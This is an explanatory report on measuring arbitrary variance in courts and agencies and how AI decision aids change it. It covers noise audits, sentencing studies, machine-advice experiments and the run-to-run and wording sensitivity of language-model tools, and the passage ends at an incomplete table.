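# Measuring whether AI assistance makes institutional decisions more consistent or more arbitrary

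## What arbitrary variance is and how AI assistance can change it

Courts, benefit agencies, immigration services and patent offices divide large numbers of similar cases among many people, and two of those people will often decide the same case differently. Relevant features of the case explain some of that difference, and the rest is arbitrary variance, or noise. Institutions have long tried to reduce it with guidelines, training and review by colleagues. Many now also give their decision-makers AI tools that produce a risk score, a recommendation or a draft, while a person still makes the decision. These tools can make decisions more consistent, but they can also add new differences, because the outcome may depend on which tool someone opened, how they worded the question and whether they took the advice.

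Before AI tools existed, judges could reach very different decisions on the same case. In *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974), federal judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont read the same report on a union official convicted at trial on nine counts of extortionate lending and related tax offences. He was over forty and had three earlier convictions, none for a similar offence. The 45 usable sentences ranged from 3 years in prison and no fine to 20 years and a $65,000 fine, and the median sentence was 10 years and $50,000. Twelve judges gave 15 years or more, and twelve gave 8 years and a $20,000 fine or less, so the spread did not come from a few outliers. Parole would have narrowed the gap, since the man would have become eligible after one year on the shortest sentence and after six years and eight months on the longest. The judges knew that nobody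 would serve these sentences, which Partridge and Eldridge thought might have widened the spread, though probably not by much.

Fischman's *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication* traces the US federal sentencing guidelines in large part to studies of disparity between judges. It also notes that the Social Security Administration defended its grid for disability decisions by arguing that it would make adjudicators more consistent.

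### Noise and bias

Scatter, or noise, is a different fault from bias, which is average error in one direction. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, illustrates the difference with teams of five friends at a shooting arcade, each friend firing one shot from a shared rifle. A biased team's shots land close together but well off the bull's-eye, and anyone could guess where a sixth shot would go. A noisy team's shots land all around the bull's-eye, so their centre may be exactly right even though hardly any single shot is.

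For decisions on a numerical scale the two combine in a simple way. The error of a decision is the decision minus the correct answer. Square the errors, average them, and:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Here bias is the average of the errors and noise is their standard deviation. Each error is the average error plus a deviation from that average. Squaring and averaging these sums eliminates the cross term, because the deviations sum to zero, so the mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared. In Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman called the equation trivial yet extremely important, because everyone already accepts that bias is a big problem and noise enters the equation in the same way.

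*Consistency in Administrative Law* (Perry, 2023) describes two English compensation decisions. Jim Robinson and Vincent Hickey were still in prison for murder, eighteen years after the crime, when it emerged that the police had fabricated the evidence. Both men claimed compensation. One assessor deducted 10 per cent from Robinson's award because of his criminal record, and a different assessor deducted 25 per cent from Hickey's, although Hickey's record was no worse.

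Suppose the right deduction was 15 per cent. The two deductions, 10 and 25 per cent, then have errors of −5 and +10 points, which average +2.5, so the squared bias is 6.25. Each deduction lies 7.5 points from their average, so the squared noise is 56.25. The sum is 62.5, which is also the average of the two squared errors, 25 and 100. If the right deduction was 10 per cent instead, the bias rises to 7.5 points and the mean squared error to 112.5, but the noise stays the same. Measuring bias requires knowing the right answer, but measuring noise does not, so researchers can run noise audits, in which many people judge the same cases, in fields where the right answer cannot be determined.

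The identity depends on squaring errors. Squaring makes one error of 20 points count as much as four errors of 10, and an error upwards count the same as an equal error downwards. A court that considers a needless year in prison worse than a year too few would want a different measure of loss, under which total error would no longer split so simply into bias and noise.

### The parts of noise

Noise has several sources, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. The usual way to separate them is to write every decision as a sum:

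decision = overall mean + case effect + decision-maker effect + decision-maker-by-case effect + occasion effect

The case effect is the variation an institution wants, since a grave case should end differently from a trivial one. The decision-maker effect is how lenient or severe a person is on average, and its spread across people is level noise. The decision-maker-by-case effect is what is particular to one person's view of one case, as when a judge of ordinary severity is harsh on tax fraud. Its spread is pattern noise. The remainder is occasion noise, the difference between one person's answers to the same case at different times. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* gives the example of a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days.

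Take three judges who each sentence the same three invented defendants, in months of prison:

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Case average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 22 | 18 | 14 | 18 |
| Case 2 | 26 | 22 | 42 | 30 |
| Case 3 | 30 | 50 | 46 | 42 |
| Judge's average | 26 | 30 | 34 | 30 |

Judge C's 42-month sentence in case 2 is the sum of 30 months (the overall mean), 0 (the case is of average seriousness), 4 (C is that much more severe than the average judge), and 8 (the remainder, specific to C and this case). Judge C is the most severe of the three on average but the most lenient in case 1.

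If the components are independent, their variances add. The variance between the case averages is 96, the variance from the judges' average severity (level noise) is about 10.7, and the variance from the remainders is about 42.7. Level noise is therefore a fifth of the noise in the table. If a chief judge told A to add four months to every sentence and C to take four off, the other four-fifths of the noise would remain.

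The table cannot separate pattern noise from occasion noise, because each judge saw each file once. If C read the file in case 2 again the following spring and gave 34 months, much of the 8-month remainder would be occasion noise. Separating the two requires repeated judgments of the same file by the same person.

The real judges of 1974 looked rather like the invented ones. Partridge and Eldridge ranked all fifty by severity in thirteen cases and found that 29 had an average rank within three places of the middle. Of those 29, 26 gave one of the ten most severe sentences in at least one case and one of the ten least severe in at least one other. Only two of the fifty judges were consistently severe and one was consistently lenient, so "hanging judges" explained very little of the disagreement. Each judge sentenced each file only once, so the changes in their ranks from case to case mix pattern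 noise with occasion noise. Partridge and Eldridge deliberately excluded differences within a single judge from their definition of disparity.

The sum has no separate term for bias. If A, B and C all punish one type of offence too harshly, the error is counted in the case effect, where it looks the same as a proper response to a serious case.

The same scheme works for yes-or-no decisions, with approvals scored as 1 and refusals as 0. Each decision-maker's average is then an approval rate. A convenient summary of the total noise is inconsistency, the probability that two randomly chosen decision-makers would decide a randomly chosen case differently.

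### When variation is not arbitrary

Two people who reach different results on one case may have had different information. A judge who watched the defendant give evidence knows things that a reader of the transcript does not, and a caseworker who telephoned the landlord may know that the tenancy has ended. If the extra information is relevant under the institution's rules, the difference it makes is legitimate. Someone who has only the outcomes cannot identify such differences, because the effect of a revealing interview is included in the same terms of the sum above as the effect of a bad mood or a private dislike. An AI tool that works from the written file has no access to the interview, so a caseworker who defers to it may disregard something true that they learned there.

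The law may also leave more than one answer open. Fischman calls this indeterminacy and measures it as the proportion of cases in which the law requires no unique result. That proportion depends on one's theory of law. Ronald Dworkin held that the law always determines an answer, even where judges miss it. H. L. A. Hart thought that the law is clear in most cases but leaves some open. The more radical sceptics believe that legal rules rarely determine the result. A follower of Dworkin must therefore count at least one of two opposite rulings as a mistake, while a sceptic may count neither as one.

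English courts accept a good deal of this openness. In the immigration appeal *Mukarkar v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2006), Lord Justice Carnwath wrote that two tribunals could come to opposite results on one set of facts "without illegality or irrationality". Two employment tribunals later disagreed about Oxford University's compulsory retirement policy. One found it lawful in May 2019, when an English professor challenged it, and the other found it unlawful that December in a claim by Professor Paul Ewart. The Employment Appeal Tribunal heard both cases together in *Chancellor, Masters and Scholars of the University of Oxford v Ewart* (2021) and let both results stand. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the appeal judges recognised that this was undesirable for the employer but thought it perfectly possible because the two tribunals had heard different evidence.

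Hickey's case is harder because the relevant facts were alike. The judge who first heard his challenge thought it incontrovertible both that a single assessor would not have made such different deductions and that the 25 per cent deduction, taken alone, was not irrational. Hickey lost there, in the Court of Appeal and in the House of Lords. The rulings establish that his assessor acted lawfully, but fifteen percentage points of his compensation still depended on who assessed it. An institution may reasonably want to reduce such differences even where no court would interfere. The raw variation between decision-makers is therefore an upper limit on the arbitrary variation. How far the arbitrary variation falls below that limit depends on what each decision-maker knew and how much discretion the rules gave them.

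### Why consistency matters, and why it is not accuracy

Fischman gives two reasons to value consistency for its own sake. The first is predictability. If every judge would decide a dispute the same way, people can foresee how officials will apply the law and plan accordingly, even if the judges agree for reasons unrelated to law. Justice Brandeis thought it could matter more that a rule "be settled than that it be settled right". The second reason is comparative justice. It seems wrong for a defendant to serve a longer sentence than an equally culpable one because a harsher judge drew the case. Some legal theorists reply that the gap is only a sign that at least one of the two sentences was wrong in itself.

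Decisions can also be consistent and always wrong. Fischman imagines a court of two judges who decide every case incorrectly and in the same way, so they are perfectly consistent. A third judge, who is always right, then joins. Two of the three pairs of judges now disagree in every case, so inconsistency rises from 0 to 2/3. By consistency alone the court has become worse, even though the share of wrong decisions has fallen from 1 to 2/3. If all the mistakes run in one direction, such as wrongful refusals, the error identity shows the same pattern: squared bias falls from 1 to 4/9, squared noise rises from 0 to 2/9, and total error falls from 1 to 6/9.

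Perry looks for a principle that avoids this trap. "Treat like cases alike" cannot mean that one wrong decision is a reason to repeat it. Wrongly imprisoning Robinson was no reason to imprison Hickey, who was equally innocent. Perry keeps a weaker version, on which fairness gives a reason to repeat an earlier decision only if that decision was correct. Suppose two officials disagree and are equally likely to be right. If the later official follows the earlier one, the result is as likely to be correct as if she had followed her own view, and a correct result will also be fair. Perry concludes that she should follow her colleague unless she is the more likely of the two to be right. On this reasoning, Hickey's assessor should have deducted 10 per cent.

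The courts have taken the opposite view. Lord Bingham held in Hickey's appeal that the assessor was not entitled to follow a decision he considered wrong. In the UK Supreme Court's *R v The Competition and Markets Authority* (2018), Lord Carnwath cited that passage and described consistency as a "generally desirable" objective but not an absolute rule.

Perry's argument, including its application to AI tools, depends on relative reliability. If ten equally reliable officials all follow whoever went first, the expected number of mistakes stays the same, but either all ten applicants get the right answer or all ten get the wrong one. The officials also no longer disagree in ways that might have alerted a supervisor. Anyone who defends steering caseworkers towards a tool's answer as fairer needs to know how often the tool and the caseworkers are each right on cases of that kind.

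### How an AI tool can change the variance

Tool-dependent variance is the difference in outcomes that comes from whether a decision-maker used an AI tool, or from which tool, version, wording or run they used. A tool can act on the scatter of decisions in four ways:

- It can pull people towards one answer. If everyone sees the same recommendation and moves towards it, level noise and pattern noise both shrink, and any error in the recommendation becomes an error that they share.
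- It can give different answers on different runs. Many generative systems choose each word partly at random, so the same file and the same question may produce another recommendation an hour later, which amounts to occasion noise in the advice.
- People can use different tools. Colleagues may have different products, different versions of one product, or their own ways of wording the question, and any of these can shift the recommendation.
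- People can follow the tool unevenly. Reliance is how far a person's final decision moves towards the advice, and an override is a final decision that departs from the recommendation; one caseworker may adopt nearly everything while a colleague overrides most of it.

These effects can work against each other within one office. If a tool recommends 30 months in case 2 and each of the three judges moves halfway towards it, their sentences change from 26, 22 and 42 months to 28, 26 and 36, and the gap between the highest and the lowest narrows from 20 months to 10. Suppose the tool also recommends 30 months in case 1, where the judges would have given 22, 18 and 14. If Judge A adopts the recommendation and the other two override it, the sentences become 30, 18 and 14, and the gap doubles from 8 months to 16. A court that kept only the final sentences could not tell that the tool had narrowed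 the gap in one case and widened it in the other, because it would have no record of what the judges would have done without the tool.

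## Noise audits, in which many people judge the same cases

A noise audit can supply the record that such a court lacks, provided that the decision-makers judge the same files without consulting one another. If only some of them have an AI tool, comparing the spread of judgments in the two groups shows how the tool affects consistency. The best-known audits did not include AI tools, but they show how much disagreement there is to remove, and most of the doubts about their method apply equally to audits of AI.

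### How an audit works

*Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016) describes audits that the researchers helped run at two financial services firms. Managers wrote realistic files of the kind their staff normally handled. The firms held the whole exercise on one day so that word of it could not spread. About 70 professionals at one firm and about 50 at the other spent roughly half the day putting a dollar figure on two to four files each. The firms did not tell them that the study concerned reliability, in case they compared notes. Before the audits, executives told the researchers they expected the figures to differ by 5 to 10 per cent, which they thought acceptable in matters of judgment.

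Kahneman and colleagues scored each pair of employees who judged a file by dividing the difference between their two figures by the average of the two. Figures of $600 and $1,000 differ by $400 and average $800, so that pair scores 50 per cent. The file's noise index is the average score over all pairs.

Executives grasp this index at once, but it does not reveal where the disagreement comes from. To split it into level, pattern and occasion noise, the organisers need several files per person. They also need to send some files back to the same people weeks later, unannounced, with names and other incidental details changed so that nobody recognises them. Suppose three caseworkers each set a monthly housing payment, in pounds, on two files, and then read both files again two months later:

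| | File 1, first reading | File 1, second reading | File 2, first reading | File 2, second reading | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker A | 185 | 205 | 275 | 275 | 235 |
| Caseworker B | 210 | 210 | 300 | 280 | 250 |
| Caseworker C | 195 | 195 | 325 | 345 | 265 |
| File average | 200 | | 300 | | 250 |

Level noise is calculated from the three averages in the last column, which are 235, 250 and 265. The mean of their squared distances from the overall average of 250 is 150.

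The calculation of pattern noise starts with the average of each person's two readings of a file, which gives 195, 210 and 195 for file 1 and 275, 290 and 335 for file 2. Each average is then compared with the figure predicted from the file and the person's general generosity. Caseworker C is £15 more generous than average, so the prediction for C on file 2 is 300 + 15 = 315, and C's actual average of 335 leaves a remainder of 20. The six remainders are 10, 10 and −20 for file 1 and −10, −10 and 20 for file 2, and their mean square is 200.

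Occasion noise is the distance between each reading and the caseworker's average for that file. The caseworker gave the same answer twice in three of the six pairs of readings. In the other three, the answers differ by £20, so each lies £10 from the pair's average, and the mean square over all six pairs is 50. The three parts add up to 400, which is also the mean squared distance of the twelve payments from their file averages. The typical deviation is the square root of this, £20.

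The estimate of 50 for occasion noise is too low because each pair's average is calculated from only two readings and shifts with them. Correcting for this doubles occasion noise to 100 and lowers each of the other two parts by about 17.

As with the three judges earlier, correcting each person's average would remove only the level noise. To reduce the pattern noise, the office would have to agree on how to treat families like the one in file 2, to whom C is particularly generous.

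### How far professionals disagree without a tool

At the larger of the two financial firms, the noise index ran from 34 to 62 per cent over six files and averaged 48 per cent. At the smaller firm, it ran from 46 to 70 per cent over four files and averaged 60 per cent. If judgments follow a bell curve, two people differ on average by about 1.13 standard deviations, so an index of 48 per cent means a standard deviation of roughly 43 per cent of the typical figure. The index was about the same among people with at least five years in the job, at 46 per cent at one firm and 62 per cent at the other. Kahneman and colleagues think that long service makes professionals more confident without bringing their judgments closer together, because few get quick and clear feedback on their decisions.

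The most quoted audit took place at an insurance company. Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019) quotes Kahneman's account, in which about 50 specialists priced routine policies that insured financial firms against fraud. According to strategy+business, the median difference was 55 per cent between underwriters' premiums for identical policies and 43 per cent between claims adjusters' payouts on identical claims. Premiums of $7,250 and $12,750 are 55 per cent apart. When Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much variation they expected between experts, the median answer was 10 per cent, or the gap between $9,500 and $10,500.

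Both financial firms completed their audits in a single day, so their figures cannot show how much of the noise came from people being inconsistent with themselves. Studies that gave people the same material twice suggest that this inconsistency can be large. Kahneman and colleagues cite software developers whose estimates of the hours needed for one task differed by 71 per cent on average between two days, and pathologists whose two ratings of the same biopsies had a correlation of only 0.61. In *Noise*, a blog post about their article, Collins reads the original pathology paper as giving 0.63 and the 71 per cent as a median, but neither correction changes the conclusion much.

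Sentencing has the longest record of audits. In the 1974 study by Partridge and Eldridge, fifty judges received thirty files, five a week. The first twenty were real reports on convicted defendants with the names, places and dates altered, and no judge received the file of a defendant he had sentenced. The judges disagreed most sharply over whether to imprison the defendant. They split on that question in 16 of the 20 cases, and in 12 the split remained after the five harshest and five mildest sentences were excluded. For one defendant convicted of transporting stolen securities, the sentences ranged from a year's probation to three years in prison. The 32 judges with more than five years on the federal bench agreed with one another no more than the newer judges did.

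Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981), in *Sentence Decisionmaking*, extended the method to federal judges across the United States and could say more about why sentences varied. In the autumn of 1979, interviewers showed 264 judges sixteen cards each, every one describing an invented bank robbery or fraud. The descriptions gave seven facts, such as the offender's age, criminal record and role in the crime. Each fact took one of two extreme values, for instance a loss of under $1,000 or of more than $100,000. The researchers balanced these values across the cards to estimate each fact's influence separately. The judges had to state how long the offender should actually serve, which removed the uncertainty about parole.

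Among the 208 judges, the facts of the case accounted for 45 per cent of the variance in prison terms. Differences in the judges' average severity, or level noise, accounted for 21 per cent, about two-fifths of the variance that the cases did not explain. The remaining 34 per cent came from interactions, mostly between particular judges and particular kinds of case, and was largely pattern noise with some occasion noise. The largest single interaction, judges' disagreement over how serious robbery is compared with fraud, accounted for 11.7 per cent of the total variance. The facts explained only 4 per cent of the variance in fines and 1 per cent of the variance in periods of supervision.

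Some of this variation had identifiable causes. Clancy and colleagues asked the judges what each sentence was meant to achieve, and a majority named the same purpose in only three of the sixteen cases. Judges tended to give longer terms when they wanted to keep the offender off the streets and shorter ones when they hoped for rehabilitation. Among 116 judges who answered all the relevant questions, their beliefs about punishment, their politics and their region explained about 40 per cent of the differences in average prison term. A defendant has no control over these differences, so to him they are noise, but a court that knew its judges' views could have predicted a good part of them.

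Both sentencing audits relied on judges who gave up their time for cases without consequences. *Noise in judicial decision-making* (Uhl and Pickett, 2025) instead used an examination for early-career judges in Poland. The results affect the candidates' careers, so they had good reason to take care. All 232 candidates had 390 minutes to sentence the same case from a court file of more than 100 pages, and had to justify their sentence at length. According to the Cambridge Institute of Criminology, where Uhl is a doctoral student, 54 per cent chose a suspended prison sentence, 30 per cent community service, 9 per cent immediate prison and 5 per cent a fine. Two candidates picked at random would therefore have chosen different types of punishment about 60 per cent of the time. Candidates who chose the same type still differed over the amount, with prison terms ranging from a few months to several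 years.

The candidates were at the same stage of their careers, so differences in experience can explain little of this spread. Because there was only one file, nobody can separate the sources of the spread. A candidate who chose immediate prison may be severe with everyone or may have disliked this defendant.

Some audits of peer review have used real decisions. In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the programme of the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS, sent 166 submissions to two separate committees of reviewers. The committees disagreed about 43 of them, or 26 per cent. Each committee accepted between a fifth and a quarter of the papers, and two committees accepting that share at random would have disagreed about roughly 35 per cent. More than half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other. The organisers repeated the experiment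 in 2021 with 882 papers, when the conference was more than five times as large, and the committees disagreed about 23 per cent. Because both committees accepted similar shares of papers, level noise can hardly have contributed, and almost all the disagreement was about which papers deserved a place.

### Giving some of the participants a machine's advice

Research on AI advice has mostly examined whether people follow it and whether it makes them more accurate. Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *(De)Noise*, found little earlier work on whether it also makes people agree, and they ran a large experiment to test this. They recruited 660 Americans from an online panel and excluded 17 who failed an attention check. The remaining 643, all laypeople, estimated the prices of New York apartments.

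Each person first practised on ten apartments and learned the true price after every guess. Everyone then estimated the same 30 apartments on the Upper West Side from a short list of facts, including floor area, number of rooms, monthly fees and distance to the subway. After that came a review phase, in which people could change their estimates, and here the researchers divided them at random into five groups:

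- The control group went through its 30 estimates again one at a time.
- The machine-advice group did the same but also saw a computer's price for each apartment. The computer used a simple linear formula fitted to 357 other apartments, and it was wrong by $143,200 on average.
- The random-pairs group saw 15 pairs of apartments side by side, chosen by chance.
- The selected-pairs group saw 15 pairs that a program had chosen because the person's ranking of the two apartments differed from the ranking most people would give.
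- The explained-pairs group saw pairs chosen in the same way, and the program also told them which apartment it thought the less expensive.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues measured accuracy by the distance between an estimate and the true price. They measured agreement by the distance between an estimate and the average estimate for that apartment. The table gives the average improvement in each during the review:

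| Group | Estimates changed | Fall in distance from true price | Fall in distance from average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 29% | $7,564 | $2,271 |
| Machine advice | 67% | $104,863 | $122,188 |
| Random pairs | 29% | $422 | −$7,773 |
| Selected pairs | 39% | $33,132 | $26,486 |
| Explained pairs | 43% | $28,054 | $26,314 |

Machine advice brought people's judgments much closer together. The changes in the control and random-pairs groups are too small to distinguish from no change, so a second look did not by itself have this effect.

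The reason is partly arithmetical. A person who starts at estimate *x* and moves a share *r* of the way towards advice *a* ends at (1 − *r*)*x* + *ra*. If everyone sees the same advice and moves by the same share, *ra* is the same for all of them, and the standard deviation of their estimates shrinks to (1 − *r*) times its former size. This happens whether or not the advice is good. Accuracy also rose in this experiment because the formula was good. Participants had tended to guess too low, and the review reduced that bias as well as the noise.

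The selected pairs worked differently, since nobody in that group saw a price from a machine. To build the program, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues had asked 800 other people which of two apartments cost more, over 1,000 different pairs. They then trained a model to predict the majority's answer, which it did correctly 98.4 per cent of the time. If a participant had priced apartment A at $600,000 and apartment B at $900,000, but most people would think A more expensive, the program would show the two side by side and invite the participant to reconsider. Seeing both descriptions at once, people could notice that they had put the lower price on the larger apartment. Those who corrected such a mistake moved closer to the order most people had in mind, and so closer to everyone else. Randomly chosen pairs seldom contain such mistakes, which probably explains why they had no effect.

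The majority's ranking also matched the true order of prices in 88.5 per cent of pairs, so agreement and accuracy improved together. Telling people the program's view brought no further improvement. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues suggest that people could guess what most others would think once they saw the two apartments together.

This method needs no record of correct answers, so it is attractive to offices that will never have one. But it increased agreement only about a fifth as much as machine advice did, and the review took longer than reviewing estimates one at a time. It also gently steers people towards the majority. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues warn that it could silence people whose views differ because they have different knowledge or experience.

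Simply warning people about noise appears to achieve less. In an undergraduate thesis, *Quantifying Effects of Automated Noise Auditing Notices and Decision Structuring*, Srinivasan (2022) asked 300 online participants to predict from short profiles whether defendants would reoffend. Some learned how much previous participants had disagreed, some answered questions meant to structure their thinking, and some took a test and received their own noise score. None of these measures reduced noise or improved accuracy. Participants who received their own score thought they were fairer, but the gap in their accuracy between Black and white defendants had widened.

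### When advice creates disagreement

Advice reliably increases agreement only if people rely on it to a similar degree. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found no reliable increase in a pilot study on predicting crime, which used the news organisation ProPublica's data on defendants scored by the commercial risk tool COMPAS. The machine's advice, which was right 58 per cent of the time, increased agreement on some defendants and reduced it on others, with no significant effect overall. Agreement typically fell where people had been right at first and incorrect advice changed some of their minds.

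In a hypothetical audit, 90 of 100 people answer a yes-or-no question correctly, so two people picked at random from the 100 disagree about 18 per cent of the time. If wrong advice persuades 30 of the 90 to change their answers, 60 answers are correct and 40 are incorrect, and the chance of disagreement rises to about 48 per cent.

Partridge and Eldridge had run a similar test on professionals long before, with a probation officer's recommendation where an AI tool's might be used today. For two of the last ten files, they randomly split the judges into halves and gave both the same report, except that one half's copy ended with a recommended sentence. The recommendation was probation with a fine in one file and three years' imprisonment in the other. Judges who saw it matched it somewhat more often, but the difference between the halves was no larger than chance could produce, and the sentences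 of judges who saw it did not clearly vary less. Each recommendation was also the median sentence in both halves, so following it would have reduced the spread.

This result is weaker than it looks. The officer who signed the recommendations was fictitious, and judges might give more weight to a colleague of known ability. The study also had only about fifty judges, split into two groups, so the statistical test that Partridge and Eldridge used could generally detect only differences of about 40 percentage points or more. By comparison, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues calculated that they needed 110 people in each group to detect a medium-sized effect.

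Few courts or agencies employ that many people on one kind of case. They can get more from the staff they have if each person judges half the files with the tool and half without it, while colleagues do the reverse. Each person's judgments with the tool can then be compared with their own judgments without it, and every file is judged both ways. The files should be in random order, because someone who has just read twenty recommendations may apply the tool's standards to the next file.

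The apartment results may not hold for professionals. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues point out that estate agents may be more accurate to begin with and so have less to gain from advice. Everyone in the machine-advice group also gave their own estimate first, then saw the same price from the same formula. Caseworkers who each asked a chatbot their own question would see different recommendations, and many would read them before forming a view. An audit that gives every participant the same output leaves out the variation between a tool's runs, which researchers can measure without participants.

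### Whether written cases can stand in for real ones

Apart from the peer reviewers, these decision-makers knew that no real person's case depended on their answers. According to the Cambridge Institute of Criminology, Uhl calls such answers "cheap talk" and doubts that busy judges pay much attention to a short description. If they skim, the researcher may mistake carelessness for real disagreement. Partridge and Eldridge shared the worry and added that a judge inclined to be tough may find it easier to be so when there is no family to hurt.

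Partridge and Eldridge also looked for signs that carelessness caused the spread. If it did, sentences should have varied less in familiar types of case, where judges can refer to many sentences of their own. They therefore looked at eight cases of common types and only at judges with more than five years on the federal bench. The sentences were about as widely spread as before. The Polish examination is better evidence on this point, because the candidates had a long file, six and a half hours and their careers at stake, and their sentences still ranged from a fine to prison. They were also writing for examiners, which if anything should have pushed them towards the conventional sentence.

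Another limitation is that the judges had only seven facts about each case. Clancy and colleagues conceded that more information might remove some of the disagreement, but said that people deciding on sentences and parole in earlier research had used no more than about five factors. They also compared their results with a study of actual federal sentences. Prior record, age, role in the crime and plea had the same order of influence on real bank robbery sentences as on the invented cases, and for fraud the main difference was in the effect of age. This suggests that the invented cases reflect how judges weigh facts on average, but it does not show that judges disagree as much in court.

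The judges also read files without meeting the defendants. Partridge and Eldridge argued that meeting the defendant would mostly shift all the judges' sentences in one direction and would seldom make the severe ones more lenient and the lenient ones more severe. They offered no data for this, and a defendant's manner may strike one judge as remorse and another as calculation. Every judge in their study read the same report by the same officer, but real defendants also face differences between the officers who write about them, so a single shared file hides some of the arbitrariness in the system. Partridge and Eldridge concluded that their figures reasonably approximated what happened in court, except in one district where judges normally discussed sentences with two colleagues beforehand.

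The reason to accept these imperfections is that comparisons of real cases have a worse one. No two real cases are identical, so when two judges sentence similar burglars differently, the cause may be a detail missing from the records, and statistical adjustment cannot rule this out. When everyone judges the same file, differences in the file cannot explain their disagreement. Having two people independently decide the same real case would avoid both problems, but institutions seldom do this.

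The artificial setting is a further problem for audits of AI, because a tool's effect on consistency depends on how much people rely on it. The researchers had deliberately let the participants who priced apartments see how poor their guesses were just beforehand, and the participants bore no responsibility for the outcome. They may therefore have relied on the machine more than a caseworker who must defend a decision to an appeal tribunal. A caseworker with sixty files to clear by Friday might rely on it even more. An audit can establish how much agreement a given degree of reliance produces, but an institution has to look at how staff use the tool's advice on real cases to learn how much they actually rely on it.

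## Repeated runs of the AI tool on the same case

To measure how much an AI tool varies, a researcher can give it one case file fifty times and count how often the answer changes. To find out why it changes, the researcher alters one thing at a time and keeps the rest the same. Each alteration corresponds to something that happens in ordinary offices:

| What the researcher changes | How the same difference arises in an office |
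|---|---|
| Nothing, so the tool receives an identical request again | A caseworker asks twice on the same day |
| The wording of the question or the file | Two caseworkers describe one claim in their own words |
| The order of the options | One form lists "approve" first and another lists "refuse" first |
| The past decisions supplied with the case | Two branches search different archives |
| The model version | The vendor updates the product overnight |
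| The vendor | Two departments buy competing products |

Repeating an identical request measures run variance, the tool's equivalent of occasion noise. Every other test picks up some run variance too, because the answer might have changed even if the request had not. *JudgeSense* (2026) removes this effect by putting each item to the model four times, twice in one wording and twice in another. If two identical requests produce the same answer 95 per cent of the time and two differently worded ones do so 88 per cent of the time, the rewording accounts for the difference of 7 percentage points.

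Subtracting run variance, meaning the changes between identical requests, can change the conclusion about why a tool is inconsistent. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested language models that compared summaries. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini changed 1.6 to 2.6 per cent of its verdicts between identical requests and 24.4 per cent when the instructions changed, so its instability came almost entirely from wording. GPT-5-mini, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, changed 11.2 to 12.8 per cent between identical requests and 14.8 per cent under new instructions, so its changes were mostly run variance. A test of new instructions alone would have attributed those changes to the wording.

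### Counting flips

The usual summary of such a test is the flip rate, the share of runs that depart from the most common answer:

flip rate = 1 − (runs with the most common answer ÷ all runs)

If a tool recommends approval in 43 of 50 runs and refusal in 7, its flip rate is 14 per cent. Some researchers instead report the probability that two runs differ, which here is 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or about 24 per cent. This is the report's measure of inconsistency, applied to runs instead of decision-makers. For yes-or-no answers it is between one and two times the flip rate, so the two measures are easy to confuse.

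Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models choose the better of two answers to each of 29 questions, and repeated every choice 50 times. The average flip rate was 13.6 per cent, but the median was 4 per cent for one model and 6 per cent for the other. Each model had a flip rate above 20 per cent on eight questions and never changed its choice on roughly a third of the 29. Yagubyan deliberately paired answers of similar quality, so tasks with a clearer right answer should produce fewer flips.

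An average flip rate needs a breakdown by case. A tool with a 10 per cent rate might depart from its usual answer in a tenth of runs on every file, or it might always give the same answer on four-fifths of files and split evenly between two answers on the rest. An audit also needs more runs than people tend to expect. If a tool departs from its usual answer on a case 5 per cent of the time, ten runs have only a 40 per cent chance of showing at least one departure, while fifty runs have a 92 per cent chance.

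An obvious remedy for variation between runs is to run the tool several times and take the majority answer. In Yagubyan's data, a vote over 11 runs matched the verdict of all 50 runs 95 per cent of the time on average. Voting reduces only this variation and does not correct an error that appears in most runs.

### Why identical requests can produce different answers

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. One different word early on can change the rest of the answer. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, so identical requests should produce identical text.

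Repeated runs of an AI tool on the same case often give different outputs, even with random sampling turned off. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 blog post from Thinking Machines Lab, traced most of this remaining variation to the way servers group requests. The grouping can change the order in which a computer adds numbers, and because the computer rounds after each addition, the order can change the total. For example, if a machine keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101.

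A vendor's server processes users' requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the model's calculation adds numbers. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation can be repeatable for one batch and still give a slightly different result in another. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) says that these differences can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks higher. A borderline applicant could therefore receive a different recommendation because the server was busier.

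Engineers can prevent this variation between runs. Thinking Machines Lab obtained identical output from a small model in 1,000 consecutive runs, though *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that this reduced processing speed by about 61.5 per cent. A perfectly repeatable tool may still be arbitrary, because it might give a different answer to a claimant who put the same facts in different words.

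### Remedies that depend on wording

In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) measured how often that happens to people who complain about their bank, using 1,000 complaints from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's public database. Two language models, instructed to preserve every fact, each rewrote every complaint in 36 styles that suggested writers of different ages, places, levels of education and social status. Three AI tools then chose between no action, a remedy without money and a payment. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each returned a single answer. The third tool, Jev, returned a probability for each remedy, and Priest counted a payment when its probability passed a threshold.

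The table shows how often the tools gave different answers about money to two versions of the same complaint. The last column is a benchmark, calculated from the share of payments, for how often the two answers would have differed if the tool had made the same number of payments at random.

| Tool | Versions that received money | Complaints with mixed decisions across the 36 styles | Two versions differed | Expected if payments were random |
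|---|---|---|---|---|
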